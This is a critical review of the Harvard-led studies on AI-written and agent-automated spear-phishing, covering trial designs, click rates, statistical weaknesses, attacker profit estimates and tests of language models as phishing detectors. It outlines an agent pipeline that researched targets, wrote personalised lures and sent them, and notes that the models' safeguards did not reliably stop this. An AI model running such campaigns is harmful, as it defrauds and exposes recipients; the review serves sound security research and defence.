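# Measuring AI-automated spear-phishing: the studies by Heiding, Lermen, Schneier and colleagues

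## What did the team set out to measure, and what did its 2023 study find?

Phishing is fraud that uses a seemingly legitimate email, text or call to get the recipient to click a link, reveal data or pay. Cedarbaum (2023), in *Can Better Training Reduce the Success Rate of Phishing Attacks?*, traces the word to the 1990s, when hackers on AOL's messaging service posed as company staff to get users' passwords. He also cites estimates from Google and the US cybersecurity agency that phishing still plays a part in at least 90% of data breaches. Spear-phishing is phishing written for a particular person or small group, using facts about them.

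Cormac Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly changes with the number of people attacked, from targeted ones, which take effort for each person. A generic email takes about as much work to write for a million recipients as for ten, while a personal one has to be researched and written for each recipient. Scalable attacks therefore reach orders of magnitude more people, and the targeted attacker has to make up the difference by choosing victims worth more than the average. For a long time, most people were not worth the trouble, which protected them fairly well.

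A language model, an AI system trained on text, can write a fluent email in seconds. If its emails deceive people as well as an expert's do, that protection weakens. A Harvard-based team tested whether they do by sending test phishing emails to volunteers and counting how many clicked. The first trial, in 2023, tested the AI's writing. In the second, in 2024, an AI tool also researched each target and sent the emails.

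Fredrik Heiding of Harvard is the first author on both studies. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Arun Vishwanath of the Avant Research Group, a cybersecurity firm, also worked on both. Jeremy Bernstein and Peter Park of MIT co-authored the first study. Simon Lermen, an independent researcher, joined for the second, along with Andrew Kao and Claudio Mayrink Verdun of Harvard. The human-written email in the 2023 trial followed Vishwanath's rules.

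### The V-Triad

Vishwanath is a former professor of communication who has spent nearly two decades studying why people fall for phishing. In his model, as Cedarbaum explains it, the deciding factor is suspicion, a feeling of unease that cues in a message may or may not trigger. People handle much of their email by habit and mental shortcut, so they may never look closely at a message without jarring cues.

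The V-Triad turns this into rules for a deceptive message. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, define its three parts as follows:

- Credibility: the message looks legitimate to the person who receives it.
- Compatibility: it makes sense for this person to receive it. An email about next semester's schedule may look perfect and still fail if it goes to a student at a different university.
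- Customizability: the message, or the website behind it, behaves as the recipient expects such things to behave.

The third part is not clearly defined. Cedarbaum takes it to mean details, such as the sender's name or the subject line, that suggest somebody prepared the message for this recipient. In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) instead list the parts as visibility, vulnerability and volatility, though they cite the same book by Vishwanath, *The Weakest Link*. Cedarbaum's independent review of that book uses the three terms from 2023, so those are the ones to use.

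Vishwanath meant the V-Triad for defenders too. An organisation that sends its staff test emails needs to know how hard each test was to interpret the results. Cedarbaum liked the idea but complained that the book seldom offers more than anecdotal accounts of the evidence. The 2023 trial therefore tested the V-Triad as much as GPT-4, and Vishwanath, who invented the V-Triad, was on the team that ran the trial.

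### How the trial worked

The team put up flyers on and around campus and wrote to university email groups, offering a $5 Amazon gift card for taking part. (Heiding and colleagues named the university as Harvard in their first white paper, for the Black Hat USA 2023 security conference, but left the name out of the text of later versions.) People who signed up answered four questions about their activities, the brands they had recently bought from, their newsletters, and which emails they liked or disliked. In the sign-up text, the team told them to expect targeted marketing emails but did not mention phishing or the recording of clicks, since mentioning either would have put people on their guard.

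Because the study involved deceiving people, the university's Institutional Review Board, which vets research on human subjects, reviewed the design first. Anyone who clicked went straight to a page that explained the study, and all participants received a full debriefing at the end. Bots had also completed the survey. The team could identify most of them because they finished in under 30 seconds, while people took four or five minutes. Removing the bots and a couple of duplicates left 112 volunteers.

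The team meant to use the answers to personalise the emails, but the answers varied too much. More than 60% of volunteers named Amazon, which the question had given as an example, and a little over 5% of answers mentioned Starbucks. The team chose Starbucks anyway, partly because a new café had opened near the campus, and used it for everybody so that differences in brand would not affect the comparison. The 2023 emails were therefore personalised only with a name, a university and a brand that students were likely to know. This is noticeably less personal than what most people would call spear-phishing, and Heiding and colleagues later classed the emails as "semi-personalized".

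A spreadsheet function then sorted the volunteers at random into four arms of about 28 people. An arm is one of the randomly assigned groups in a trial, each of which gets a different kind of email. Chance decides who lands in which arm, so a big enough difference in clicks points to the emails and not to the people. The four were:

- Control: a generic phishing email aimed at Starbucks customers, which the team took from an online collection of real scams. The other emails are measured against this one.
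- GPT-4: an email offering a $25 gift card, written by OpenAI's GPT-4. The team tried several requests before settling on one.
- V-Triad: the same offer, written by people who followed Vishwanath's rules. It was short, carried a logo, and addressed the recipient by name as a student of the university.
- GPT-4 with V-Triad (the combined email): GPT-4 wrote the text, but people kept adjusting the request until the result read well and mentioned the university, and then added a logo.

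Three days later the team sent the same email again to everyone who had not clicked. A click on either copy counted, so these rates reflect up to two emails per person.

### The click rates

The click-through rate is the share of email recipients who clicked a link in the message. Heiding and colleagues reported two figures for each arm. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Arm | Everyone in the arm | Active participants only | Share of the arm left out of the second figure |
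|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 19% | 28% | about 32% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% | about 32% |
| V-Triad | 69% | 79% | about 13% |
| GPT-4 with V-Triad | 43% | 81% | about 47% |

The team calculated a second set of click rates because many volunteers did not answer the follow-up email. All 112 had said at sign-up that they wanted the gift card, but only 77 replied and claimed it. The team suspected that the rest seldom checked their email and might never have seen the phishing message. The second set therefore covers only active participants, meaning everyone who clicked plus the non-clickers who answered the follow-up. This excludes only non-clickers, so it can only raise the rates.

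Excluding silent non-clickers raises an arm's click rate by an amount that depends on how many of them the arm had. Dividing the lower rate by the upper one gives the share of participants who remained. The exclusion removed about an eighth of the V-Triad arm and almost half of the combined arm.

### Did the combined email match the V-Triad?

Heiding and colleagues wrote that the combined approach did "as well or better" than the human one, while taking less time and skill. They were slightly more cautious in their conclusion, writing "almost as well or better". The upper figures support the claim, with 81% for the combined email and 79% for the V-Triad email, but the lower figures of 43% and 69% do not.

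The claim therefore depends on whether it is right to exclude people who never answered the follow-up. Of the 28 volunteers in the arm, about 16 did not click the combined email, and about 13 of those 16 never answered the follow-up. If chance put many people who ignore their inbox into that arm, the upper figure is closer to the truth. But students who recognized the first gift-card email as phishing might well have ignored the follow-up because it also mentioned a gift card, even though the team wrote that this one was real. In that case, the correction removed people the email had failed to deceive. The published figures are not enough to tell which happened, but random assignment only protects a comparison that includes everyone assigned to each arm, which is a good reason to rely more on the lower figures.

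The small numbers make it worse. A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with a measured result: 3 heads in 10 coin tosses is compatible with a fair coin, and 300 in 1,000 is not. The 2023 paper has no confidence intervals. For arms of 28 people, a standard formula gives these 95% ranges around the lower figures:

- Control: roughly 9% to 37%
- GPT-4: roughly 16% to 49%
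- V-Triad: roughly 50% to 83%
- GPT-4 with V-Triad: roughly 27% to 61%

For these particular texts, the V-Triad email clearly beat both the control email and the one GPT-4 wrote by itself. It is uncertain whether GPT-4's email did better than the control, an old scam from an archive, since an 11-point gap could easily be luck. The V-Triad email's 26-point lead over the combined email is about the largest that chance would produce, and the combined email's 2-point lead at the upper figures is no evidence that it did better.

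The team had calculated in advance that 100 to 125 volunteers would be enough, assuming that the differences would be large. That was enough to detect a gap like the 50 points between control and V-Triad, but showing that two good emails are equally good takes far more people.

### Four emails, not four methods

Everyone in a group also received the same text, except perhaps for a name, so the trial compared four emails. Any quirk of one email counts for or against the whole method that produced it, and more volunteers would not have fixed this problem.

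GPT-4's email did not mention the university, although the request had specified its students. A small correction to the request fixed this for the combined email. Some of the gap between 30% and 43% may come from that one omission, which GPT-4 might not have repeated on another try. The combined email also told students to sign in with their university account, which the V-Triad email did not. That instruction could put off a wary student, regardless of who or what wrote it. Such accidents would tend to cancel out across twenty different emails per method, but with only one per method, they are part of the result.

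Other features of the trial affect the size of the rates more than the ranking of the emails. Every email had a footer disclosing that the message was part of a research study and did not come from Starbucks. Only one participant mentioned it. The team argued that the comparison still holds because the footer was identical in all four arms. That is reasonable, but the footer could have raised or lowered all four rates. Some readers may have clicked because the email was evidently harmless, and others may have ignored it because they had no interest in a study.

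The volunteers were also unusually likely to find the phishing emails plausible, because they had signed up for marketing emails and were expecting a gift card, and these were marketing emails about a gift card. The 19% for the control email looks high for a generic scam, and Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, the peer-reviewed version of the study, that arbitrary phishing emails probably get fewer clicks in real life. The 69% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of students who would fall for a well-made phishing email on an ordinary day.

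The GPT-4 results are now dated. When Heiding and colleagues looked back at the AI-written emails of 2023, they judged that only 25% had needed no changes, against 71% of those from their 2024 trial. The rest of the 2023 emails all had faults of credibility or relevance, not just wording. The 2023 shares are exact quarters, which suggests that the team scored very few emails, perhaps four. The 2023 trial recorded how one email performed when a model of that time wrote it with little help, and how another performed when the model had more help.

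### Why people clicked, or did not

The team asked all participants to explain in their own words why they had or had not clicked the link. It grouped the answers under six features of the email and divided each group into reasons for trust and reasons for suspicion. The features were the email's look, language, offer, logic, relevance to the reader, and sender.

The same cue often made some participants trust the email and others suspect it. One participant "wanted the reward and appreciated the gift", while another reasoned that the company "would never give away things for free". Some people were persuaded because the email was relevant to them, such as a volunteer who thought it seemed right because they were a Starbucks customer. Eight people (7%) found it odd that the sender's address was not an official company one, though the team notes that they may have gone back and checked only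 after someone asked them.

That caution applies to nearly all of these answers. People who clicked immediately saw the page revealing the study, so they explained their behaviour knowing that the email was a test. People who did not click explained themselves about a week after the email arrived. Both groups may have given sensible reasons for something they did in a second or two out of habit, which is how people often respond to such emails in Vishwanath's own model.

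Heiding and colleagues concluded from the contradictory answers that a one-size-fits-all approach does not work, either for deceiving people or for training them to resist. The claim about training is plausible, because if a free gift alarms one person and tempts another, no single warning sign will protect both. The claim about deception fits poorly with their own results, since more than two thirds of the people who received the V-Triad email clicked, even though it was the same for everyone apart from the name.

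### The 60% figure

Many readers will know the 2023 trial from the *Harvard Business Review* article *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, in which Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) wrote that 60% of participants "fell victim to artificial intelligence (AI)-automated phishing". They called this rate comparable to that of human experts and attributed it to research published earlier that year, which fits the peer-reviewed version of this trial.

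Further down, the same article gives click-through rates of 37% for GPT-4, 74% for the V-Triad and 62% for the two together. These are the midpoints of the 2023 ranges, which were 30–44%, 69–79% and 43–81%. Because the two rates in each range have different bases, their midpoint is not the click rate of any actual group, and for the combined arm it hides a gap of 38 points. The article omits the control group's rate.

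Only the combined arm came close to 60%, but people had steered that email, rejected earlier drafts and added the logo, and the article calls the method "semi-automated". It uses "automated" for the email from GPT-4 alone, which it puts at 37%, half the human experts' 74%. The figures to cite for what AI did without a human editor in 2023 are 30% of everyone who was sent the email, or 44% of active participants, along with the fact that people still chose the brand, gathered the volunteers' details and sent the messages.

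## Can an AI agent run a whole spear-phishing campaign as well as human experts?

For the second trial, in 2024, the team built an AI agent to do nearly all the work that people had still done when GPT-4 wrote the email. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as web search, and carry out several steps by itself.

### From a name to a click

The team gave the tool a list of people. For each person, the tool worked through the same stages:

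1. Search: GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, looked for public information about the person on social media, personal websites and employers' pages. Security researchers call this open-source intelligence (OSINT). The search usually ended after two to five sources.
2. Profile: the tool compiled what it had found, such as the person's latest projects, interests and collaborators.
3. Email: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote an email to suit the profile. The team had compared emails from several models and liked Claude's best.
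4. Sending: the tool sent the email.
5. Recording: every email had its own link, so the tool could log who clicked and when. The link led to a survey about the study.

The models' safeguards did not reliably prevent any of this.

Heiding and colleagues call a campaign fully automated if AI models generate it, carry it out and adapt it without human intervention. Their trial covered somewhat less. People recruited the targets and wrote and refined the instructions for the emails. The team designed the tool to learn from which emails got clicks, but reported no test of whether its emails improved. The campaign also ended at the click, with no password or money at stake. The tool did everything between the human setup and the click by itself, which is the work that makes spear-phishing expensive for a human attacker.

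The AI's research on its targets was mostly accurate. According to the team's summary, *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, a manual check of 51 profiles found that 88% were accurate and useful, 8% covered the right person but contained little of use, and 4% described the wrong person. These shares correspond to about 45, 4 and 2 profiles. Because the sample is small, the true share of accurate and useful profiles could be from about 77% to 94%.

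The tool also started with each volunteer's affiliation and field, such as computer science at a particular university, which the volunteers had given at sign-up. This helped it tell them apart from other people with the same name. An attacker working from a staff directory would have the same details, but one who had only a name would probably get more wrong profiles. Students and researchers may also be easier to look up than most people, because they often have papers and university pages online.

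### The 2024 trial

The team recruited 101 volunteers much as it had in 2023, again without mentioning phishing or click tracking, and assigned them at random to four arms:

- Control: a generic email adapted from real spam, inviting researchers to a paid workshop.
- Human expert: an email that members of the team wrote, following the V-Triad and the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence, such as authority and scarcity. It invited students of any background to join interdisciplinary research projects.
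- Automated: emails that the tool researched, wrote and sent by itself. In the example that the team published, written for one of its own members, the email mentioned a recent paper by the recipient and proposed working together on a related project.
- Hybrid: emails from the same tool, which two members of the team checked and could change before sending.

The "human experts" therefore came from the team that built the tool.

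| Arm | Text | Clicks | Click-through rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The same for everyone | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human expert | The same for everyone | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Automated | Different for each person | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| Hybrid | Different for each person | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The team gave a count only for the expert arm, but the exact percentages imply 26 automated and 25 hybrid emails. Elsewhere in the paper, the team lists 25 automated and 26 hybrid. If someone swapped the labels, the two rates should be swapped too, which changes nothing important. The intervals in the table come from the Wilson formula, as do the error bars in the journal version.

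### How close is "on par"?

Heiding and colleagues concluded that the automated emails performed "on par" with the expert email. The two rates are almost identical, but with about 25 people per arm, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. The expert email could be much better or much worse than the automated emails. The team tested each arm against the control but never tested the automated emails against the expert one.

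The team had again planned for only 100 to 125 people. Shrinking the margin from 28 points to 10 would require about 190 people in each of the two arms.

The gap between the automated emails and the control is much more certain, at 42 points, give or take about 23. A gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but the ratio is still imprecise. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, the version of the paper in the programme of a 2025 machine learning conference, described the automated emails as 350% better than the control. One more click on the control email would have lowered that figure to 250%, and one fewer would have raised it to 600%.

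Human checking made no visible difference. The automated and hybrid arms each got 14 clicks, and the hybrid rate is 2 points higher only because that arm had one fewer participant.

### The control email

The control email differed from the others in its offer as well as its personalisation. It asked the reader to pay $320 for an eight-week workshop, while the expert email and the published automated example offered research work. Many people who would look at a research opening have no interest in buying a course, however well written the email is.

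The workshop also appears to have ended before the email went out. It was due to start on 1 February 2024, with a discount for registering before 25 January, but the expert email and the automated example had deadlines in mid-November 2024. A volunteer who read the dates had no reason to click. The email's greeting had a grammatical mistake.

Real spam often has such faults, and the team wanted the control email to represent ordinary phishing. The email was probably less obvious than real spam, because the team removed several candidates that spam filters had blocked in early tests. It did this to measure people's reactions rather than the filters' performance. The team had expected fewer than 5% of people to click, and 12% did, but that was only three people.

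In the trial, a tailored offer of research work got many more clicks from university people than a crude advert did. The trial cannot show how much of the 42-point difference came from the tool's research on each person. That would take a fifth group, sent the same kind of offer without personal details. The expert email is the closest the trial comes to this.

### One expert email, with a faulty link

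Everyone in the automated arm got a different text, so no single phrase could determine that arm's result. The expert arm's 54% came from one text, a weakness it shared with the 2023 trial.

The email also had a mistake in 11 of the 24 copies, where the link ran past the intended words to the end of the message. Eight of the 11 people who got those copies clicked (73%), compared with 5 of the 13 who got the correct version (38%).

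In the journal version, Heiding and colleagues compared the 11 with the full expert arm and noted that the difference, 72% against 54%, is not statistically significant. The full arm includes the 11, so it makes more sense to compare them with the other 13. That gap is twice as large but could still be due to chance. The team suggested that a bigger link may catch the eye, or that a small mistake may make an email look more human. If the fault did help, the email as intended would have done worse than 54%, and the tool may have beaten it, but 13 people are too few to tell.

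The expert email was also less personal than the tool's emails. Heiding and colleagues call it semi-personalised, meaning that the writer knows roughly what the recipients study or work on, and they call the tool's emails hyper-personalised. Members of the team researched four targets and wrote to them by hand, but only to time the work, so the trial did not compare the tool with an expert who had researched each recipient. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) later made that comparison in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* and found click rates of 10.0% for automated emails and 24.2% for hand-written ones.

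### Did the research on each person help?

The expert email and the tool's emails went to similar people, but only the tool researched each recipient. If that research had a large effect, the tool's emails should have done better than the expert email, but they did not.

In each AI arm, about 40% of the written answers mentioned personalisation as a reason to trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert arm and none in the control arm. One participant wrote, "the content was specific to me and included relevant information about my research". The most common reason for suspicion was the sender.

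As in 2023, people gave these reasons after the fact, so the reasons are weak evidence about what made anyone click. Heiding and colleagues also sorted the answers into categories by discussion, and they acknowledge in the journal version that they cannot show independent researchers would have sorted them the same way.

With a margin of 28 points, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and the faulty link may have raised the expert arm's rate. Another explanation, from Heiding and colleagues, is that one email about interdisciplinary research suited everyone in the trial because they were all students or researchers. They expect the same email to fail in a company or a mixed group, where the tool could still adapt to each person. That seems likely, but the trial didn't include such a group.

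### The people who never responded

Only 60 of the 101 participants clicked the link or claimed the reward within a week, which was how the team defined activity. Of those, 44 clicked and only 16 claimed the reward without clicking. The team suggested that some of the other 41 may not check their email regularly, in which case the true click rates would be higher.

That is possible, but the objection from 2023 applies here too. Someone who spotted one suspicious email may well have ignored the next. The team did not say how many people in each arm were silent, so we can't check whether they affected one arm more than another. The rates in the table at least count everyone who was sent an email.

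### How much did AI improve between 2023 and 2024?

Heiding and colleagues also present the 2024 results as evidence of rapid progress. In 2023, 30% of people clicked the link in the email GPT-4 wrote alone, and 69% clicked the link in the human-written V-Triad email. A year later, the rates for AI and human-written emails were both 54%.

The gap closed partly because the human rate fell by 15 points. Human experts presumably did not get worse at phishing in a year, but the studies differed in other ways. The offer changed from a gift card to research work, the volunteers were different people, and in 2023 everyone who had not clicked got the email a second time. If such differences can lower the human rate by 15 points, they can also distort the AI rate in either direction. The groups were also so small that either the AI's 24-point rise or the human fall could be due to chance.

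The team's other evidence is that the share of AI-written emails needing no changes rose from 25% to 71%. The 25% figure, from 2023, probably comes from just four emails, because the team had produced only four with GPT-4 alone, one for the volunteers and three for a test of phishing detection. One good email out of four is compatible with a true share from about 5% to 70%.

The two sets of emails also came from very different processes. In 2023, GPT-4 got a short request for something like a gift-card offer to students. In 2024, Claude got a profile of the recipient and a long set of instructions that people had refined through extensive testing. The improvement probably comes partly from a better model and partly from the profile and the human work on the instructions.

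The 71% may be too high. In the hybrid arm, people edited the emails before sending them and changed the text of 12 of the 25 (48%). If the 71% covers all 51 AI-written emails, as the team's description suggests, only about 15 needed a change, which leaves about 3 among the 26 automated emails that the team graded afterwards. The same tool wrote both sets for randomly assigned people, so their quality should have been similar. The team seems to have found more to fix when editing than when grading, although it also thought many of its edits were unnecessary. By the stricter standard of the hybrid arm, 52% needed no change to the text.

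In the journal version, Heiding and colleagues make the contrast look even larger by comparing the 88% of profiles that were accurate in 2024 with the 25% from 2023, which measures the writing of emails rather than research on people. The 2023 trial involved no automated research, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 88%.

The team originally included a projection for 2025 and predicted that AI would soon outperform human experts. The projection was a straight line through the results for 2023 and 2024. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the fit is not evidence of a trend. A line through the click rates of 30% and 54% would reach 78% in 2025 and pass 100% in 2026. AI may well have overtaken experts since then, but the projection is not evidence that it has.

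### From conference talk to journal article

The claim that full automation works as well as human experts predates the trial. In a May 2024 *Harvard Business Review* article, Heiding and colleagues wrote that their new research had automated the entire phishing process with "equal or greater success rates". But *Devising and detecting spear phishing using data scraping, large language models* (2024), the abstract for the team's BSides Las Vegas talk that August, still lists a similar click rate as a hypothesis and the results as "TBD".

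The plan in August was for 200 participants, about twice as many as the trial ended up with. With 200 people in four arms, the margin of error on the comparison between the tool and the expert email would have been about 20 points instead of 28, which is still too wide to show that the two are equal.

The team released its results in late 2024. Heiding and colleagues then published an extended version in the journal *Expert Systems with Applications*, online in February 2026 and in the issue of 5 June 2026. They added the confidence intervals, more detail on how they designed the control and expert emails, and the caveats about the faulty link and the written answers. They left out the figure of 60 active participants and the chart with the projection.

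The journal version includes estimates of what it would cost to screen emails with newer models, such as GPT-5, but the team did not run the trial again. The click rates still come from the 101 volunteers in 2024, and the AI emails were written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

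## Does automation pay for attackers, and can the same models protect recipients?

An email that deceives as many people as an expert's is a bigger threat if it also takes far less time and money to make. For the four targets they handled manually, Heiding and colleagues report spending an average of 23 minutes 27 seconds researching each one and 10 minutes 10 seconds writing the email, about 34 minutes in total. Checking and correcting a hybrid email took 2 minutes 41 seconds, about 92% less. A fully automated email needed no human time after setup and cost about four cents in fees to OpenAI and Anthropic.

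At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, 34 minutes of work costs about $19. Four people is a tiny sample, but no plausible timing error would eliminate the difference between $19 and four cents.

In 2023, before the tool existed, Heiding and colleagues estimated that manual spear-phishing was worthwhile only if each success earned at least $13.30. They projected that full automation would lower this minimum to $0.34. They assumed that the attacker's time was worth $100 an hour and that both methods would deceive 66% of people.

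### Profit per hour

The later calculation, in the journal version, compares phishing with an ordinary job:

Profit per hour = (click rate × conversion rate × payoff − fixed cost) ÷ hours per email − hourly wage

The conversion rate is the probability that a click turns into money for the attacker. The team used a middle value of 2.35% and a payoff of $136. The fixed cost is five cents for an AI-written email and one cent for a human-written one. A negative result means the attacker would earn more in a normal job.

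Each automated email earns $1.72 (0.538 × 0.0235 × $136), or $1.67 after the fixed cost. The team allowed one minute of human time per email, so an hour's work brings in about $100, or about $66 after subtracting the US wage. The expert email also earns about $1.72 per target, but each one takes 30 minutes, so an hour's work brings in $3.44, a loss of $31 after the wage.

| Wage and conversion rate | Control | Human expert | Automated | Hybrid |
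|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wage, 0.6% | −$34.2 | −$33.7 | −$11.2 | −$24.6 |
| US wage, 2.35% | −$33.1 | −$31.1 | $65.7 | $7.4 |
| US wage, 7.9% | −$29.6 | −$22.9 | $309.6 | $108.8 |
| Global average wage, 0.6% | −$1.9 | −$1.4 | $21.1 | $7.7 |
| Global average wage, 2.35% | −$0.8 | $1.2 | $98.0 | $39.7 |
| Global average wage, 7.9% | $2.7 | $9.4 | $341.9 | $141.1 |

Almost all of the tool's advantage comes from sending 60 emails an hour instead of two. That rate assumes each email takes one minute. At two minutes per email, the $66 would fall to about $16, and at half a minute it would rise to about $166.

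The hybrid figures are probably too high. The team apparently averaged the hourly profit of individual emails, which gives too much weight to the quick ones. Hybrid emails in this calculation took an average of 4:24 (minutes and seconds), longer than the 2:41 the team reports elsewhere. Putting the 4:24 average into the formula gives an hourly profit of about −$11 at the US wage and the middle conversion rate, not $7.4.

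The formula also gives the break-even value of a victim. At the US wage and the middle conversion rate, spending half an hour of expert work on each target pays only if each success brings in at least about $1,360. With the tool, the threshold is about $50. On these numbers, far more people are worth targeting individually than when Herley was writing.

### How many targets before the tool pays for itself?

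The team estimated that building the tool took 260 hours, at $62 an hour for a machine learning engineer, which comes to $16,120. Dividing that by the profit per email gives the number of targets needed to break even. Here the team used the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, so the minute of human time costs about four cents:

- At a 7.9% conversion rate, each email earns $5.69, and the attacker needs 2,832 targets.
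- At 2.35%, each earns $1.63, and the attacker needs 9,878.
- At 0.6%, each earns $0.35, and the attacker needs 45,860.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* has slightly higher numbers (2,859, 10,213 and 54,123) because the team used a Russian wage of $5.47 at the time. At the US wage and the lowest conversion rate, every email loses money, so the tool never breaks even.

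The tool needs fewer targets to break even than to out-earn the expert. By Heiding and colleagues' own formula, it becomes more profitable than the expert somewhere between 15,400 and 16,000 targets, although they state that about 5,000 are enough at any of the three conversion rates. At the highest rate, the expert would make about $23,400 from 5,000 people and the tool about $12,300 after its development cost. However, the expert would need 2,500 hours to reach 5,000 people, while the tool's operator would need about 83.

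### How reliable are the inputs?

Nobody has a credible public estimate of how often a phishing click leads to a payment, so the team used conversion rates from ordinary marketing. The lowest is for real estate and the highest is for food and drink. The team says the true rate could be higher, because someone deceived once may be easier to deceive again, or lower, because some people realise their mistake after clicking. The $136 payoff is an industry average that covers everything from useless passwords to large frauds.

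The calculation also leaves out the work of turning a click into money, so the team says its profit estimates are probably too high. At 60 emails an hour and the middle conversion rate, the tool produces about three paying victims every four hours. If getting the money from each victim took an hour of work, the $66 would fall to about $22.

The 30 minutes allotted to the expert is a bigger problem. That is roughly the time needed to research and write to one person, but the expert email in the trial was one text sent to 24 people. The calculation therefore combines the cost of individual emails with the click rate of a shared one. If the half hour is spread over all 24 recipients, the expert earns about $48 an hour at the US wage, not −$31. At the global wage, the shared email earns slightly more per target than the tool and has no development cost to recover.

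Heiding and colleagues reply that a large, mixed audience would need a separate text for each group. That is true, but an attacker can already make $48 an hour with groups of 24, and many company departments are larger. The tool's clearest advantage is over an attacker who has to research every target, because it makes that research almost free.

### "Up to 50 times" more profitable

Both versions of the paper state that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but neither contains a calculation that gives 50. The closest figures are the ratios of the tool's hourly profit to the expert's. In the earlier version, the expert makes a profit in only one case, where the tool makes about 55 times as much. In the journal version, the ratio is about 36 at the highest conversion rate and 82 at the middle one.

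Ratios like these are not very informative, because they grow without limit as the expert's profit approaches zero. For the same targets and ignoring development costs, the tool's total profit is about 1.2 times the expert's at the highest conversion rate and 2.7 times at the middle one.

The claim has spread anyway. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* quotes it from Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report, along with click rates of 54% and 12%, which Microsoft presents as a 4.5-fold increase. All of these numbers match the 2024 trial, so they probably come from the same 101 volunteers and not from Microsoft's own customers.

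### Can language models catch the emails?

Many spam filters look for known malicious content, and an email written for one person has no earlier copy to match. Ordinary filters blocked none of the AI-written emails in the 2024 trial, so the team tested whether language models could do better.

In 2023, the team gave 20 emails, 16 of them phishing and four legitimate, to GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard and ChatLLaMA. The models did much better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked only what it was for. Claude, which performed best, identified all four GPT-4 emails as malicious when asked the first question, but only one when asked the second. Bard's answers were unstable. When the team repeated the question, Bard often raised its estimate by 10 to 20 points each time, until it rated even harmless emails as certain to be suspicious.

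Heiding and colleagues wrote that the models sometimes outperformed people at detecting phishing, but they counted every volunteer who did not click as having detected it, including those who may never have opened the email.

A second small test, in 2024, tried five models on 20 emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified all 20 correctly when primed. Mistral's model flagged many legitimate emails as suspicious, so the team's statement that priming did not increase false positives is not true of every model.

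The main test used 381 emails. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each one from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counted as a detection.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 11% | 0% |
| AI-written, sent to real people in the trial | 51 | 15% | 100% |
| AI-written, for invented people | 250 | 18% | 100% |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 69% | 81% |
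| Written by human experts | 9 | 55% | 100% |

Claude caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. The ten it missed were all ordinary phishing, which the team had expected to be easy to detect. GPT-4o missed most of the AI-written phishing emails, so an organisation can't assume that every capable model will detect phishing reliably.

The 97.25% comes from 363 emails, about 300 of which came from one tool with one set of instructions, so they may share features that other attackers' emails lack. Claude often gave the sender's address and other sender details as its reason for suspicion. An email from a colleague's hijacked account would not have that warning sign.

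### The cost of false alarms

The 18 legitimate emails are too few to show that Claude rarely raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails, it would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 18. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% would take about 300 legitimate emails without a mistake.

Even a 1% false-positive rate would be high. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails and 1% are phishing. A filter as good as Claude catches 97 of the 100 phishing emails. If it also flags 1% of the 9,900 legitimate ones, it raises 99 false alarms, so about half of its warnings are wrong. At a 15% rate, it would raise 1,485 false alarms for the same 97 catches, and people would soon ignore the warnings.

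Heiding and colleagues put the price of screening 1,000 emails at $3.36 with GPT-5, $4.17 with Gemini 3 Pro and $8.94 with Claude Opus. They calculated that, at the lowest conversion rate, the prevented losses cover this price only if phishing makes up at least 0.69% of email with GPT-5, 2.56% with Gemini 3 Pro and 1.12% with Claude Opus. They cite an estimate that the real share is about 1%.

The team did not test how well these newer models detect phishing and relied on its earlier detection results. The published shares also fit the formula only if people click every phishing email. With the trial's 54% click rate, the shares would rise to about 1.3%, 2.1% and 4.8%, all above the estimated 1%. At the highest conversion rate, however, the published shares are below 0.2%, and screening easily pays for itself. The formula also counts only the money the attacker gains, although a company may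 lose much more in a break-in, and it leaves out the cost of false alarms.

### Does awareness training work?

In their 2024 article for managers, Heiding and colleagues ranked companies partly by how often the companies train staff to spot phishing. The top level requires monthly training and an employee satisfaction rate above 85%. Neither is evidence that employees click on fewer phishing links, and the largest recent trials suggest that common kinds of training barely help.

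Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who had just completed their annual training did no better than those who hadn't done it for over a year, according to the University of Chicago's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Common Types of Cybersecurity Training*. The trial also randomly assigned embedded training, which people receive right after they fall for a test email. heise online reports the benefit as 1.7 percent in *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, reached a similarly negative conclusion with 12,511 people at a US financial technology firm.

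*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), by contrast, reports that regular test emails with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. That result is complicated by summer holidays, when about a quarter of employees were away in any given week, and by staff turnover, since new employees made up a disproportionate share of those who fell for the emails. The randomised trial of 19,500 people is stronger evidence.

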